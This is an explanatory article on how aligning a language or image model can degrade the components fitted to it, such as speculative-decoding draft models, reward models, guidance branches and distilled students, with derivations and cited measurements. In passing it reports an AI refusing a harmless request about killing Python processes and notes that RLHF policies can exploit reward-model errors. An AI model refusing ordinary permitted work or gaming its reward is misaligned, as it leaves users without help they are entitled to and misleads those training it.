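# How aligning one model can break the components that depend on it

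## Which parts of an AI system depend on a model staying the same?

A deployed AI system usually consists of several models and procedures. A chat service may run one large language model to write the answers, a smaller one to speed up the writing, and a classifier to screen for harmful content. Other models helped to train the large one before release. Engineers fitted many of these parts to one version of the main model or computed them from its outputs. Such a part is called a dependent component. When the developer trains the main model further, its outputs change but the dependent component doesn't. The system can then lose speed, quality or safety, and this loss is called a regression. The usual remedy is to retrain or recalibrate the component on the changed model's outputs, which is called refitting.

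Preference tuning and safety training matter most here. Preference tuning trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgement, prefer. Safety training is meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful outputs. Either can achieve its goal and still leave other components set up for the model's earlier behaviour.

### A request to a language model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines tokens as words, subwords or characters. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, the prompt, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and form a probability distribution over tokens.

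Suppose a user asks how to kill a Linux process ("kill" is the standard command for stopping a program). For simplicity, assume that only three tokens can open the reply, and that the model gives "Use" a probability of 0.70, "To" 0.25 and "I" 0.05. The serving software samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model also defines a distribution over complete responses. In this sense, researchers who train or steer a model call it a policy.

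Operators can make the probabilities more or less even before the software samples a token. They usually do this with temperature, a number that the software divides the model's raw scores by before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probabilities in the example become about 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01, and at 2 they become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens altogether. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, treat all such settings as ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution. A new temperature, like a newly trained model, therefore changes the distribution that other components have to match.

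Running a large model once per token is slow, so many services use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens. The large target model then checks all of them in a single pass, keeps those that satisfy a statistical test and adds one token of its own. In a demonstration by Leviathan and colleagues, a 97-million-parameter target model needed only nine passes to produce a 38-token sentence with a 6-million-parameter draft model. Chat applications may also use separate models as safety filters to screen prompts and responses. Lambert gives WildGuard and Llama Guard as examples.

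### What alignment training does to the odds

The standard method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains the model to follow instructions, then collects human comparisons between responses and uses them to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a simpler method that trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Researchers have since adapted DPO for image generators, as *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes.

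Much of the change is in style. Lambert shows how two versions of the open model Tülu 3 answered the same question, one with only instruction training and one with preference tuning added. The answers contain similar information, but the first version wrote four paragraphs of prose, while the second wrote a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels and bulleted lists. Style differences that a reader may not care about still change the token probabilities at many positions, because a list marker is now likely where a plain sentence used to begin.

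Safety training can use the same methods with different examples, and it makes a model more likely to refuse requests, sometimes including harmless ones. Lambert reproduces a 2023 reply in which Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to kill Python processes on a server, though he cautions that deployment settings such as the system prompt contributed to refusals like this.

Suppose, then, that safety training moves the odds in the Linux example to 0.20 for "Use", 0.10 for "To" and 0.70 for "I", so that most replies now open with "I" and continue with "cannot". KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far such a change has taken the model. For a new distribution P and an old distribution Q,

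$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each token is under P than under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The example gives about 1.51 with natural logarithms, and the result is this large because the token "I" was rare and is now common. Swapping P and Q gives 0.97, so KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people in the field often call it one.

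### A request to an image model

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) describes how Stable Diffusion performs these steps in a compressed representation, which a decoder turns into a picture at the end. At each step, a neural network receives the noisy image and the user's prompt and estimates the noise. The sampler uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner image and passes it back to the network.

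Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, added a second estimate to each step. The same network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler pushes the result away from the empty-prompt estimate:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=(1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c)-w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here z is the noisy image, c the prompt, ε the network's noise estimate and w the guidance strength. At w = 0 the empty-prompt term drops out. Raising w tends to improve individual images but reduce the variety among them. The developer deletes the prompt from a random share of the training examples so that the network also learns to work without one. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method.

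### The components and what they take for granted

During RLHF, a policy can find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy, often of the instruction-trained model the run started from, and the penalty assumes that this particular copy is a good one to stay close to. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), in its account of DPO, also requires both the reward model and the reference model to stay fixed while the policy changes.

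The reward model is usually a retrained copy of the instruction-following model that outputs a single score. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer. Developers use such models in training and when the system answers. In guided decoding, the scores help choose tokens or partial answers. In repeated sampling, the system generates many answers and may keep the one with the highest score. These uses all depend on the responses being similar to those the reward model was trained on.

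A draft model is assumed to predict what the target model would produce. The acceptance rate (the share of drafted tokens that the target accepts) and the acceptance length (the average number of tokens gained per check) measure how well it does so. Because each draft has to predict a particular target, vLLM (2025), the project behind a widely used open-source serving program, trains a separate draft for each one and reports that this reduces latency by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

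An image model that uses guidance makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The empty-prompt estimate, or guidance branch, has to describe images in general so that the difference between the two isolates what the prompt adds. Both estimates come from the same network, so training it to make better prompted images also changes the guidance branch, even if the developer didn't intend that.

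Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, using either text the teacher wrote or its full token probabilities. The student copies the teacher as it was when it produced that data, and anyone who deploys the student assumes that this version is still the one worth imitating. Many draft models are also students, distilled from their target model.

### Slower answers, worse answers, failed training

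Some regressions only slow the system down. Leviathan and colleagues proved that speculative decoding leaves the target model's output distribution unchanged whichever draft model it uses, so a poor draft model only wastes computation. In their formula, the acceptance rate is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. In the Linux example, a draft model that exactly matched the target's old probabilities had its first token accepted every time before the safety training. Afterwards, the acceptance rate for that token is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05, or 35%.

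Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation*, paired a draft model fitted to the open model Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised in mathematics. Acceptance length on school-level maths problems dropped substantially, though not to zero. The comparison tested the effect of specialising in a subject, not of alignment training. *When Drafts Evolve* (2026) describes the same mismatch during reinforcement learning, where the policy changes throughout the run and a fixed draft model saves less and less time. This is closer to alignment training, but developers also use reinforcement learning to teach mathematics and programming.

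In other cases the answers themselves get worse. *Unconditional Priors Matter!* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined image models that developers had fine-tuned for new tasks, such as drawing an object from another angle. Fine-tuning had damaged the empty-prompt estimate, and the guidance formula spread the damage to prompted images. The researchers replaced that estimate with one from the original base model or another pretrained model, and left the fine-tuned model otherwise unchanged. For Versatile Diffusion, which produces variations of a picture, using the estimate from Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved a standard error score called FID (lower is better) from 8.38 to 6.68. The replacement needed no training, so the improvement is good evidence that the damaged estimate caused part of the loss. Here too the change was task fine-tuning.

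Damage can also appear later, in the next training run. A developer who tunes a model against an unsuitable reference gets a worse model, and may blame the new data or the settings. *PC-Diffusion* (2025) lists sensitivity to the quality of the reference model among the main weaknesses of DPO-style tuning for image generators, and attributes instability and bias to it. This shows a problem with preference tuning, which is different from showing that an earlier round of alignment spoiled the reference. Stressing the weakness also helps the case for the paper's own method, which needs no reference model.

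### Why the software reports nothing

Most of these failures raise no error message. Serving software can detect a missing file or a matrix of the wrong size, but an outdated draft model still takes in tokens and returns probabilities in the expected format, so the software accepts them as valid input.

Ordinary software faults are often easier to notice than a component left outdated by a change to the model it depends on. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) counted 664 bugs that appeared while engines were serving requests, and 363 of them were crashes. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 errors from two popular serving programs in which requests returned normally but quality fell. One bug cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common benchmark by nearly 30% with no warning, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses. These errors were coding mistakes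 unrelated to alignment. In about half of the resolved cases, developers found the cause partly by comparing the program with another one running the same model. That method would probably miss an outdated component, because both programs would run it correctly and agree.

In speculative decoding, a mismatch between the draft and target models shows up in the performance figures. Modular's *speculative decoding*, a guide for users of the company's serving software, advises that an acceptance rate below roughly 50% usually means a poor match. Someone has to monitor that rate, though, and reward models and distilled students have no equally convenient metric.

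### How far the evidence reaches

Much of the published evidence concerns fine-tuning in general. The best-measured cases above involve mathematics and image tasks, and they show that a component can become mismatched with the model it depends on when that model changes. Determining how much mismatch preference tuning or safety training causes would require studies that test alignment training itself.

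Preference tuning a model by reinforcement learning might hurt its draft model less than specialising it in mathematics does. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that reinforcement learning tends to end up closer to the starting model, in KL divergence, than supervised fine-tuning does, though this may not hold for preference tuning. Safety training could still change the model's outputs a lot on a narrow set of prompts, as in the Linux example, and that change would barely affect an average over ordinary traffic.

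## How can improving one model make the whole system worse?

Engineers like to build software from modules, parts that one team can improve without touching the rest. A faster sorting routine can't harm the program that calls it if it still sorts correctly. Trained models are rarely this modular, because nobody can write down exactly what they should output. The components that depend on a model rely on its actual outputs, including its mistakes, so a change that improves the model on its own test can make those components worse.

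### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described this problem in 2015, well before the first aligned chat services. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, they called it the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In their basic example, if the distribution of one of a model's inputs changes, the best weights for all the other inputs may change too. They apply the same principle to training settings and the choice of data.

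One of their examples closely resembles the case of an aligned model and its dependent components. Suppose a model always overestimates how likely users are to click on an advertisement. A second model takes these estimates as input and learns during training to discount them. The first model's owners then correct the error without telling anyone. The second model still discounts the estimates, which are now accurate, so its own predictions get worse.

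Sculley and colleagues also warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's outputs without the model owners' knowledge, so the owners can't tell what an update will break. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old outputs until someone has checked the new ones, though the copy goes stale and somebody has to maintain it. All this comes from engineering experience, and the paper doesn't measure how often such failures happen.

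*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested systems that use a language model to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query, replacing the model with a newer version while keeping the prompt the same. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements that the older model had got right. Going back to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements, so the upgrade was an improvement overall but still broke some cases that used to work. A different prompt produced much higher losses in nearly every model family. New versions differ from old ones in many ways, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

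### When retraining doesn't repair the damage

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether improving one model can make a system worse even after engineers have retrained everything that depends on it. They call the model that supplies outputs upstream and any model that uses them downstream. In a self-defeating improvement, the upstream model's test error falls but at least one downstream model's error rises, even after engineers retrain that downstream model on the new outputs with the same learning algorithm. Training all the models together might avoid the problem, but this is often impractical. For instance, the upstream model may belong to a cloud provider, or hundreds of other models may depend on it.

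To explain how this can happen, the researchers split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let R be the error of the downstream model that the engineers actually trained, and R* the lowest error any system could achieve. Let R₁ be the lowest error that any downstream model could achieve using this upstream model's outputs, and R₂ the lowest that the chosen type of downstream model could achieve with them. Then

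$$R-R^*=\underbrace{(R_1-R^*)}_{\text{upstream}}+\underbrace{(R_2-R_1)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{(R-R_2)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

If an update makes the total go up, at least one of these terms must have gone up.

The upstream error rises when the new outputs contain less of the information the downstream task needs. An image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs in nearly the same way, which makes it harder for a second model to tell breeds apart. The upstream test doesn't detect this loss because it doesn't cover breeds.

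Approximation error rises when the upstream model's outputs improve in a way the downstream model is too simple to use. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that can separate two groups of points only with a straight line. The improved upstream model places the points more accurately, but the true boundary between the groups is curved, so the straight line makes more mistakes than before.

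The estimation error rises when a good downstream model exists but is harder to find with the available data. In one illustration, the classifier can draw curves but has only six training examples. After the upstream improvement, the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to determine it.

A system with several upstream models can also fail through what the researchers call upstream compatibility error. If one upstream model improves until it makes the same predictions as another, the downstream model loses the information it got from their disagreements. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found signs that commercial models do improve in this overlapping way. When one service got better, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that all its competitors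 got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible improvements. They were concerned with people who choose between services and didn't study models connected in a pipeline.

Wu and colleagues then looked for self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras, as a self-driving car might. The upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity, so nearby objects shift much more than distant ones. A fixed procedure turns the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate detectors for cars and pedestrians then take the point cloud and the images as input.

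The old upstream model was trained to minimise errors in depth. The researchers trained a new one to minimise errors in disparity, which reduced the average disparity error on a standard driving dataset from 1.28 to 1.21. They trained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each model's outputs. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional detection, where higher is better.

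| Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby people only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

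Car detection got slightly worse with both designs, probably because the new model was less accurate at long range. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from 1.12 to 1.20 beyond 40 metres. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, where a small error in disparity causes a large error in depth. The upstream test gave credit for the improvement at close range, which did little for car detection. Better disparity estimates can help, since Point-RCNN scored 68.06 on cars with perfect ones.

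The pedestrian result is harder to explain this way, because the test only counted people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. Frustum PointNet held steady in the table but dropped from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored positions as seen from above. They suspected that distant pedestrians in the training data, whose point clouds had become noisier, made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When they removed those pedestrians and retrained, the new upstream model beat the old one with both designs.

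This supports the paper's diagnosis, but reducing the training data only partly fixes the upgrade. With Point-RCNN, the new model and the reduced data together scored 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 that the old system had reached with all the data. A team using that design would have replaced one model, worked out what was wrong with the other and retrained it twice, only to get roughly the same score as before.

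Something similar could happen after safety training. If a developer refits a draft model on ordinary traffic, it will have few refusals to learn from, which raises the estimation error. A very small draft model may also be unable to predict which requests the target will now refuse, however much data it is trained on, and that would be an approximation error. Wu and colleagues didn't test language models, but their decomposition doesn't depend on the type of model.

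### How a reward reshapes a distribution

Alignment training changes a model's outputs in a way that a short formula can describe, at least in the ideal case. In RLHF, the developer wants a high reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a given prompt, the aim is to find the distribution π over responses y that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

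Here r is the reward, π_old is the reference model and β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

*Direct Preference Optimization* derives the solution in a few steps. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into one average, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_old(y)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

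The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its own total, Z, gives a proper distribution, π_new. The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π_new, minus log Z. Z doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π_new itself:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

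Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by a constant so that all the probabilities add up to one. Mathematicians call this exponential tilting. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution and that control theorists had used it for years before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

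Suppose each response is a single token, and the old model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With β = 1, alignment multiplies the second token's probability by e, about 2.72, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

| Token | Reward | Old probability | New, β = 1 | New, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
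| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Third | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The most likely token has changed in both cases, but a draft model fitted to the old probabilities would still propose the first token most often. The first and third tokens became less likely, although the reward never penalised them, because the probabilities have to add up to one. The ratio between these two unrewarded tokens is still 2.5 to 1.

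The KL divergence from the old distribution is only about 0.12 with β = 1 and 0.45 with β = 0.5, compared with 1.51 for the refusal example in the previous section. A fairly small divergence is therefore enough to change the most likely token.

*Direct Preference Optimization* used a β of 0.1 in most of its experiments and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, the second token in the example would get more than 99.9% of the probability. However, the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The formula also describes an ideal that a real network may not be able to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't reach it, a small β can push training towards a very small set of outputs, reducing variety more than the formula predicts.

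### Why a small average can hide a large change

Real responses contain hundreds of tokens, and the reward usually applies to the response as a whole. The formula still determines what happens to each token. If s is the text so far and t a possible next token, adding up all the ways the response could continue gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(t\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(t\mid s)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid s,t]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid s]}$$

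The numerator is the average of the exponential factor over the old model's continuations after it has chosen t, and the denominator is the same average before the choice. If choosing t makes no difference to the reward, the ratio is one and the token's probability doesn't change. Once a reply has begun "I cannot help with", the next few words have little effect on the reward. The large changes in probability should come at points where the next token can still affect the reward substantially.

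Averages hide this pattern. If the first token of a 500-token reply has a divergence of 1.51, as in the refusal example, and no other position changes, the average per token is only 0.003, even though that first token determines whether the user gets an answer or a refusal. If only one request in a hundred triggers the change, the average over all traffic drops to 0.00003.

Measurements on aligned models show some of this concentration. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama 2 with the aligned chat versions. Across 100 test samples, the KL divergence between them was largest in roughly the first ten tokens of the response. For a math problem about the price of pastries, the base model's most likely opening was "##", the start of a heading, while the chat model's was "To", as in "To find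 the total cost".

Much of the difference was stylistic. The researchers retrained only the base model's final layer, which converts its internal state into token scores, to imitate the chat model. This removed nearly all of the early divergence and cut the rate of unsafe answers on a set of harmful questions to zero, the same as the chat model's. On mathematics, however, the retrained layer recovered an average of 58% of the improvement, and it still got the sum wrong on the pastry question. Some later changes, such as one correct digit in a total, are evidently rare and important but not stylistic. Llama 2's chat models had both instruction training and preference tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

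*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why safety training mostly affects the opening tokens of a response. A base model that has already written the start of a refusal will usually finish it, because such text normally continues that way. Training therefore has little to correct in the later tokens.

The most detailed recent measurements come from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward depends on a checkable answer. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. It measured a symmetric variant of KL divergence at every token of the trained models' answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for one version and more than 83% for the other, which was trained without a KL penalty.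 On average, the changes were largest at the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. At positions that changed noticeably, the most likely token was different about 70% of the time, but the new one was usually already among the base model's top three.

The team then tested whether these few positions mattered. They had the more lightly changed version write answers, but used the base model's token at points of high divergence. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5%, cut accuracy from about 25% to about 8%, the base model's original accuracy. Inserting about 38 of the trained model's tokens into each of the base model's answers raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%.

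This is strong evidence that a handful of tokens can account for most of an improvement, but mathematics training isn't preference tuning, and the proportions could be quite different for a reward that favours a certain style throughout. The training method also matters, because when the team fine-tuned the same model on example answers, the changes were larger and spread over the whole response. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues in the previous section, and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports the same pattern.

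The choice of prompts can hide a change just as effectively. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety, aiming to change the whole response rather than just the opening words. Divergence from the base model stayed high across tokens on safety prompts but was very low on general prompts.

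## Why does speculative decoding slow down after the target model is tuned?

We can calculate how much a shift in a model's probabilities slows speculative decoding. The share of drafted tokens that the target accepts depends only on the two models' probabilities, and the time saved depends largely on that share. Measurements on real systems are harder to interpret because most come from models retrained for mathematics, code or medicine.

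### How the target checks a draft

At each position in the text, let q(x) be the draft model's probability for token x and p(x) the target model's. *When Drafts Evolve* sets out the standard algorithm, which repeats four steps:

1. The draft model samples k tokens one after another, and the software stores the probabilities q.
2. The target model takes in the text with all k drafted tokens attached and computes its own probabilities p at every position in a single pass.
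3. The software goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and accepts each one with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). A token that is at least as likely under the target as under the draft always gets through.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It samples a replacement in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), the amount by which the target's probability exceeds the draft's. If it accepts all k tokens, it samples one extra token from p.

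The draft proposes x with probability q(x), and the software then accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Multiplying the two gives min(p(x), q(x)), and adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate:

$$a=\sum_x q(x)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)=\sum_x \min(p(x),q(x))$$

This is the overlap between the two distributions. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that it equals one minus their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q.

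The replacement rule keeps the output distribution identical to the target model's. The software rejects a draft token with probability 1 − a, and the excess probabilities max(0, p − q) also add up to 1 − a. A token x therefore appears as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)) and as an accepted draft with probability min(p(x), q(x)). These two probabilities add up to p(x).

In the three-token example from the previous section, suppose the old model is the draft and the aligned model is the target. At β = 1, alignment cut the probabilities of the two unrewarded tokens from 0.50 to 0.33 and from 0.20 to 0.13, so the software accepts them only about 66% of the time when the draft proposes them. It always accepts the rewarded token, whose probability rose from 0.30 to 0.54. The acceptance rate was 1 before alignment and is now 0.33 + 0.30 + 0.13 = 0.76. When the software rejects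 a token, it always substitutes the rewarded one, because no other token became more likely. At β = 0.5, the acceptance rate is 0.54.

At a temperature of 0, each model always picks its most likely token, so the acceptance rate at each position is either 0 or 1. In this example, alignment changed the target model's most likely token, so the rate at this position falls from 1 to 0. If alignment shifts the probabilities without changing the most likely token, the rate stays at 1.

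### From acceptance to speed

Every check yields at least one token, either a replacement or the extra token at the end. It yields at least two if the target accepts the first drafted token, which has probability a, and at least three if it accepts the first two, which has probability a². For k drafted tokens, the expected number of tokens per check is

$$1+a+a^2+\dots+a^k=\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

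Drafting takes time too. If each drafting step takes a fraction c of the time a target pass takes, one round takes as long as 1 + ck target passes. Dividing the tokens per check by 1 + ck gives the speed relative to ordinary decoding. The last column below assumes c = 0.1.

| Target model | Acceptance rate | Tokens per check, k = 4 | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 1 | 5 | 3.6× |
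| Aligned, β = 1 | 0.76 | 3.1 | 2.2× |
| Aligned, β = 0.5 | 0.54 | 2.1 | 1.5× |

The calculation assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one. This is roughly true when a server handles few requests, because its processors have computing power to spare. In *Taming the Long-Tail*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a 3.62-fold speedup for a 32-billion-parameter model with one request at a time and 64 tokens per check. With 32 simultaneous requests, the speedup was only 1.70-fold, but checking 16 tokens at a time instead raised it to 2.48-fold.

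Longer drafts can slow generation for the same reason. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) lengthened the draft from three tokens to seven while training Qwen3-8B to reason. Acceptance length rose from 2.77 to 3.48, but generation speed fell from 1.53 times normal to 0.71 times. A service that slows down after a model update may therefore just have more traffic or different settings, and the acceptance rate is a better sign of a mismatched draft model than speed.

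The formula also assumes that every position has the same, independent chance of acceptance. Alignment can concentrate its changes in a few places, and the slowdown then depends on how many there are. Suppose safety training lowers acceptance to 35% at the first token of a reply, as in the Linux example, and the draft is perfect everywhere else. With four drafted tokens, a 500-token reply takes 100 checks if the target accepts the first token and 101 if it doesn't. A 20-token refusal takes four checks or five. A style preference that changes a token in every other sentence would slow decoding much more, even though each change matters less to the user than a refusal.

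Developers often record how far training has moved a model in KL divergence, and this puts a floor under the acceptance rate. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

$$a\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)/2}$$

With divergences of 0.12 and 0.45, the acceptance rates in the three-token example must be at least about 0.75 and 0.53, just below the actual values. Real drafts are imperfect even before the target is tuned, but at any given position, tuning can lower the acceptance rate by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new targets. A developer could estimate this worst case from the two target models alone. The actual result can be better, since tuning sometimes makes a model more predictable.

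This limit holds only if the draft model's predictions stay the same. In many current systems they change, because the draft model takes the target's internal states as input.

### Reusing a draft on a specialised model

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the same draft after the target changes. They trained a draft for Qwen2.5-7B on 68,000 general conversations, then ran it unchanged with three related specialised models, using five benchmarks per subject. For comparison, they retrained all the draft's parameters on 68,000 public examples from the relevant subject. They also repeated the maths test with a pair of 14-billion-parameter models. The table shows average acceptance length, with speed relative to ordinary decoding in brackets, for one request at a time.

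| Target model | Reused, temperature 0 | Refitted, temperature 0 | Reused, temperature 1 | Refitted, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.19 (0.84×) | 4.69 (3.07×) | 1.10 (0.69×) | 2.88 (1.83×) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.75 (1.18×) | 4.59 (2.77×) | 1.31 (0.80×) | 3.86 (2.04×) |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medicine) | 2.15 (1.39×) | 3.89 (2.47×) | 1.49 (0.92×) | 2.52 (1.47×) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 1.79 (1.28×) | 4.53 (3.08×) | 1.66 (1.19×) | 4.30 (2.81×) |

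The old draft model made the maths model slower than it was with no draft model. At a temperature of 1, it also slowed down the code and medical models.

Lin and colleagues define acceptance length as the number of drafted tokens accepted. But some of their averages exceed 5, and the drafts were at most five tokens deep, so the figures probably include the token that the target adds at every check. If so, the maths model accepted only about one drafted token in every five checks, even though each draft contained up to 60 candidate tokens, arranged as a tree of alternative continuations.

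The type of draft model may explain part of this collapse. The draft model was based on EAGLE-2, which belongs to a widely used family of small draft networks that take the target's internal states as input. Retraining the target changes both those states and its outputs, so an old draft model receives unfamiliar input and has to predict a new distribution. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

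It also gives little indication of how much preference tuning would slow decoding. Lin and colleagues call their targets fine-tuned but don't describe how the developers trained them. The maths and code models in particular probably had heavy further pretraining on specialised text, which would change a model much more than preference tuning normally does. In one example, the refitted draft did better on the code model partly by predicting conventional tokens such as "def" and "return", which hints that style matters. The researchers conclude that refitting mainly corrects for shifts in preference and formatting, but a single example is weak support for this.

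Their results on how to refit a draft are more widely useful. Training the draft on answers generated by the new target, instead of public example answers, raised acceptance length on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 4.40 to 4.83. Keeping only the half of the examples that differed most from general conversation gave 4.79. The whole refit took two hours on four high-end GPUs, compared with 5.1 hours for training a new draft from scratch. A team that has just aligned a model can generate this kind of data itself.

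### Chat models and preference-tuned targets

*Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding* (2024) tested a case closer to alignment training. It paired the same 68-million-parameter draft model with LLaMA-13B and with Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on chat conversations. The acceptance rate was 0.76 with LLaMA and 0.49 with Vicuna on general instructions, and 0.55 and 0.36 on translation. With four drafted tokens, the formula gives 3.1 tokens per check for LLaMA and 1.9 for Vicuna on general instructions. This loss is substantial but much smaller than the collapse on the maths model, perhaps because this draft was an independent small model that didn't use the target's internal states.

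Llama 2's chat models had preference tuning, but Vicuna had only supervised training. The same study also tried draft models fine-tuned for chat. These matched both Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2 better than the original drafts did, though they matched the base models slightly worse. Since the same change to the draft helped with both chat targets, a good part of the mismatch probably comes from the format and style of chat, which the two share.

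*When Drafts Evolve* also tests a preference-tuned target. Its method, OnlineSPEC, refits the draft while the system answers users. Each check of the draft's output already shows where the draft and target disagree, so the software can reuse the target's probabilities as training data. With the draft method Hydra and the preference-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, one version of OnlineSPEC raised acceptance length on GSM8K from 1.52 to 2.94 and nearly doubled the speed. With Vicuna-7B, acceptance length rose from 2.14 to 2.69 and speed rose by 26%. The target stayed fixed in these experiments, so they show how much a better-fitted draft can speed up an aligned model, but not how much alignment had slowed it.

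A direct test would pair the same draft model with a target model before and after preference tuning or safety training, using identical prompts. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

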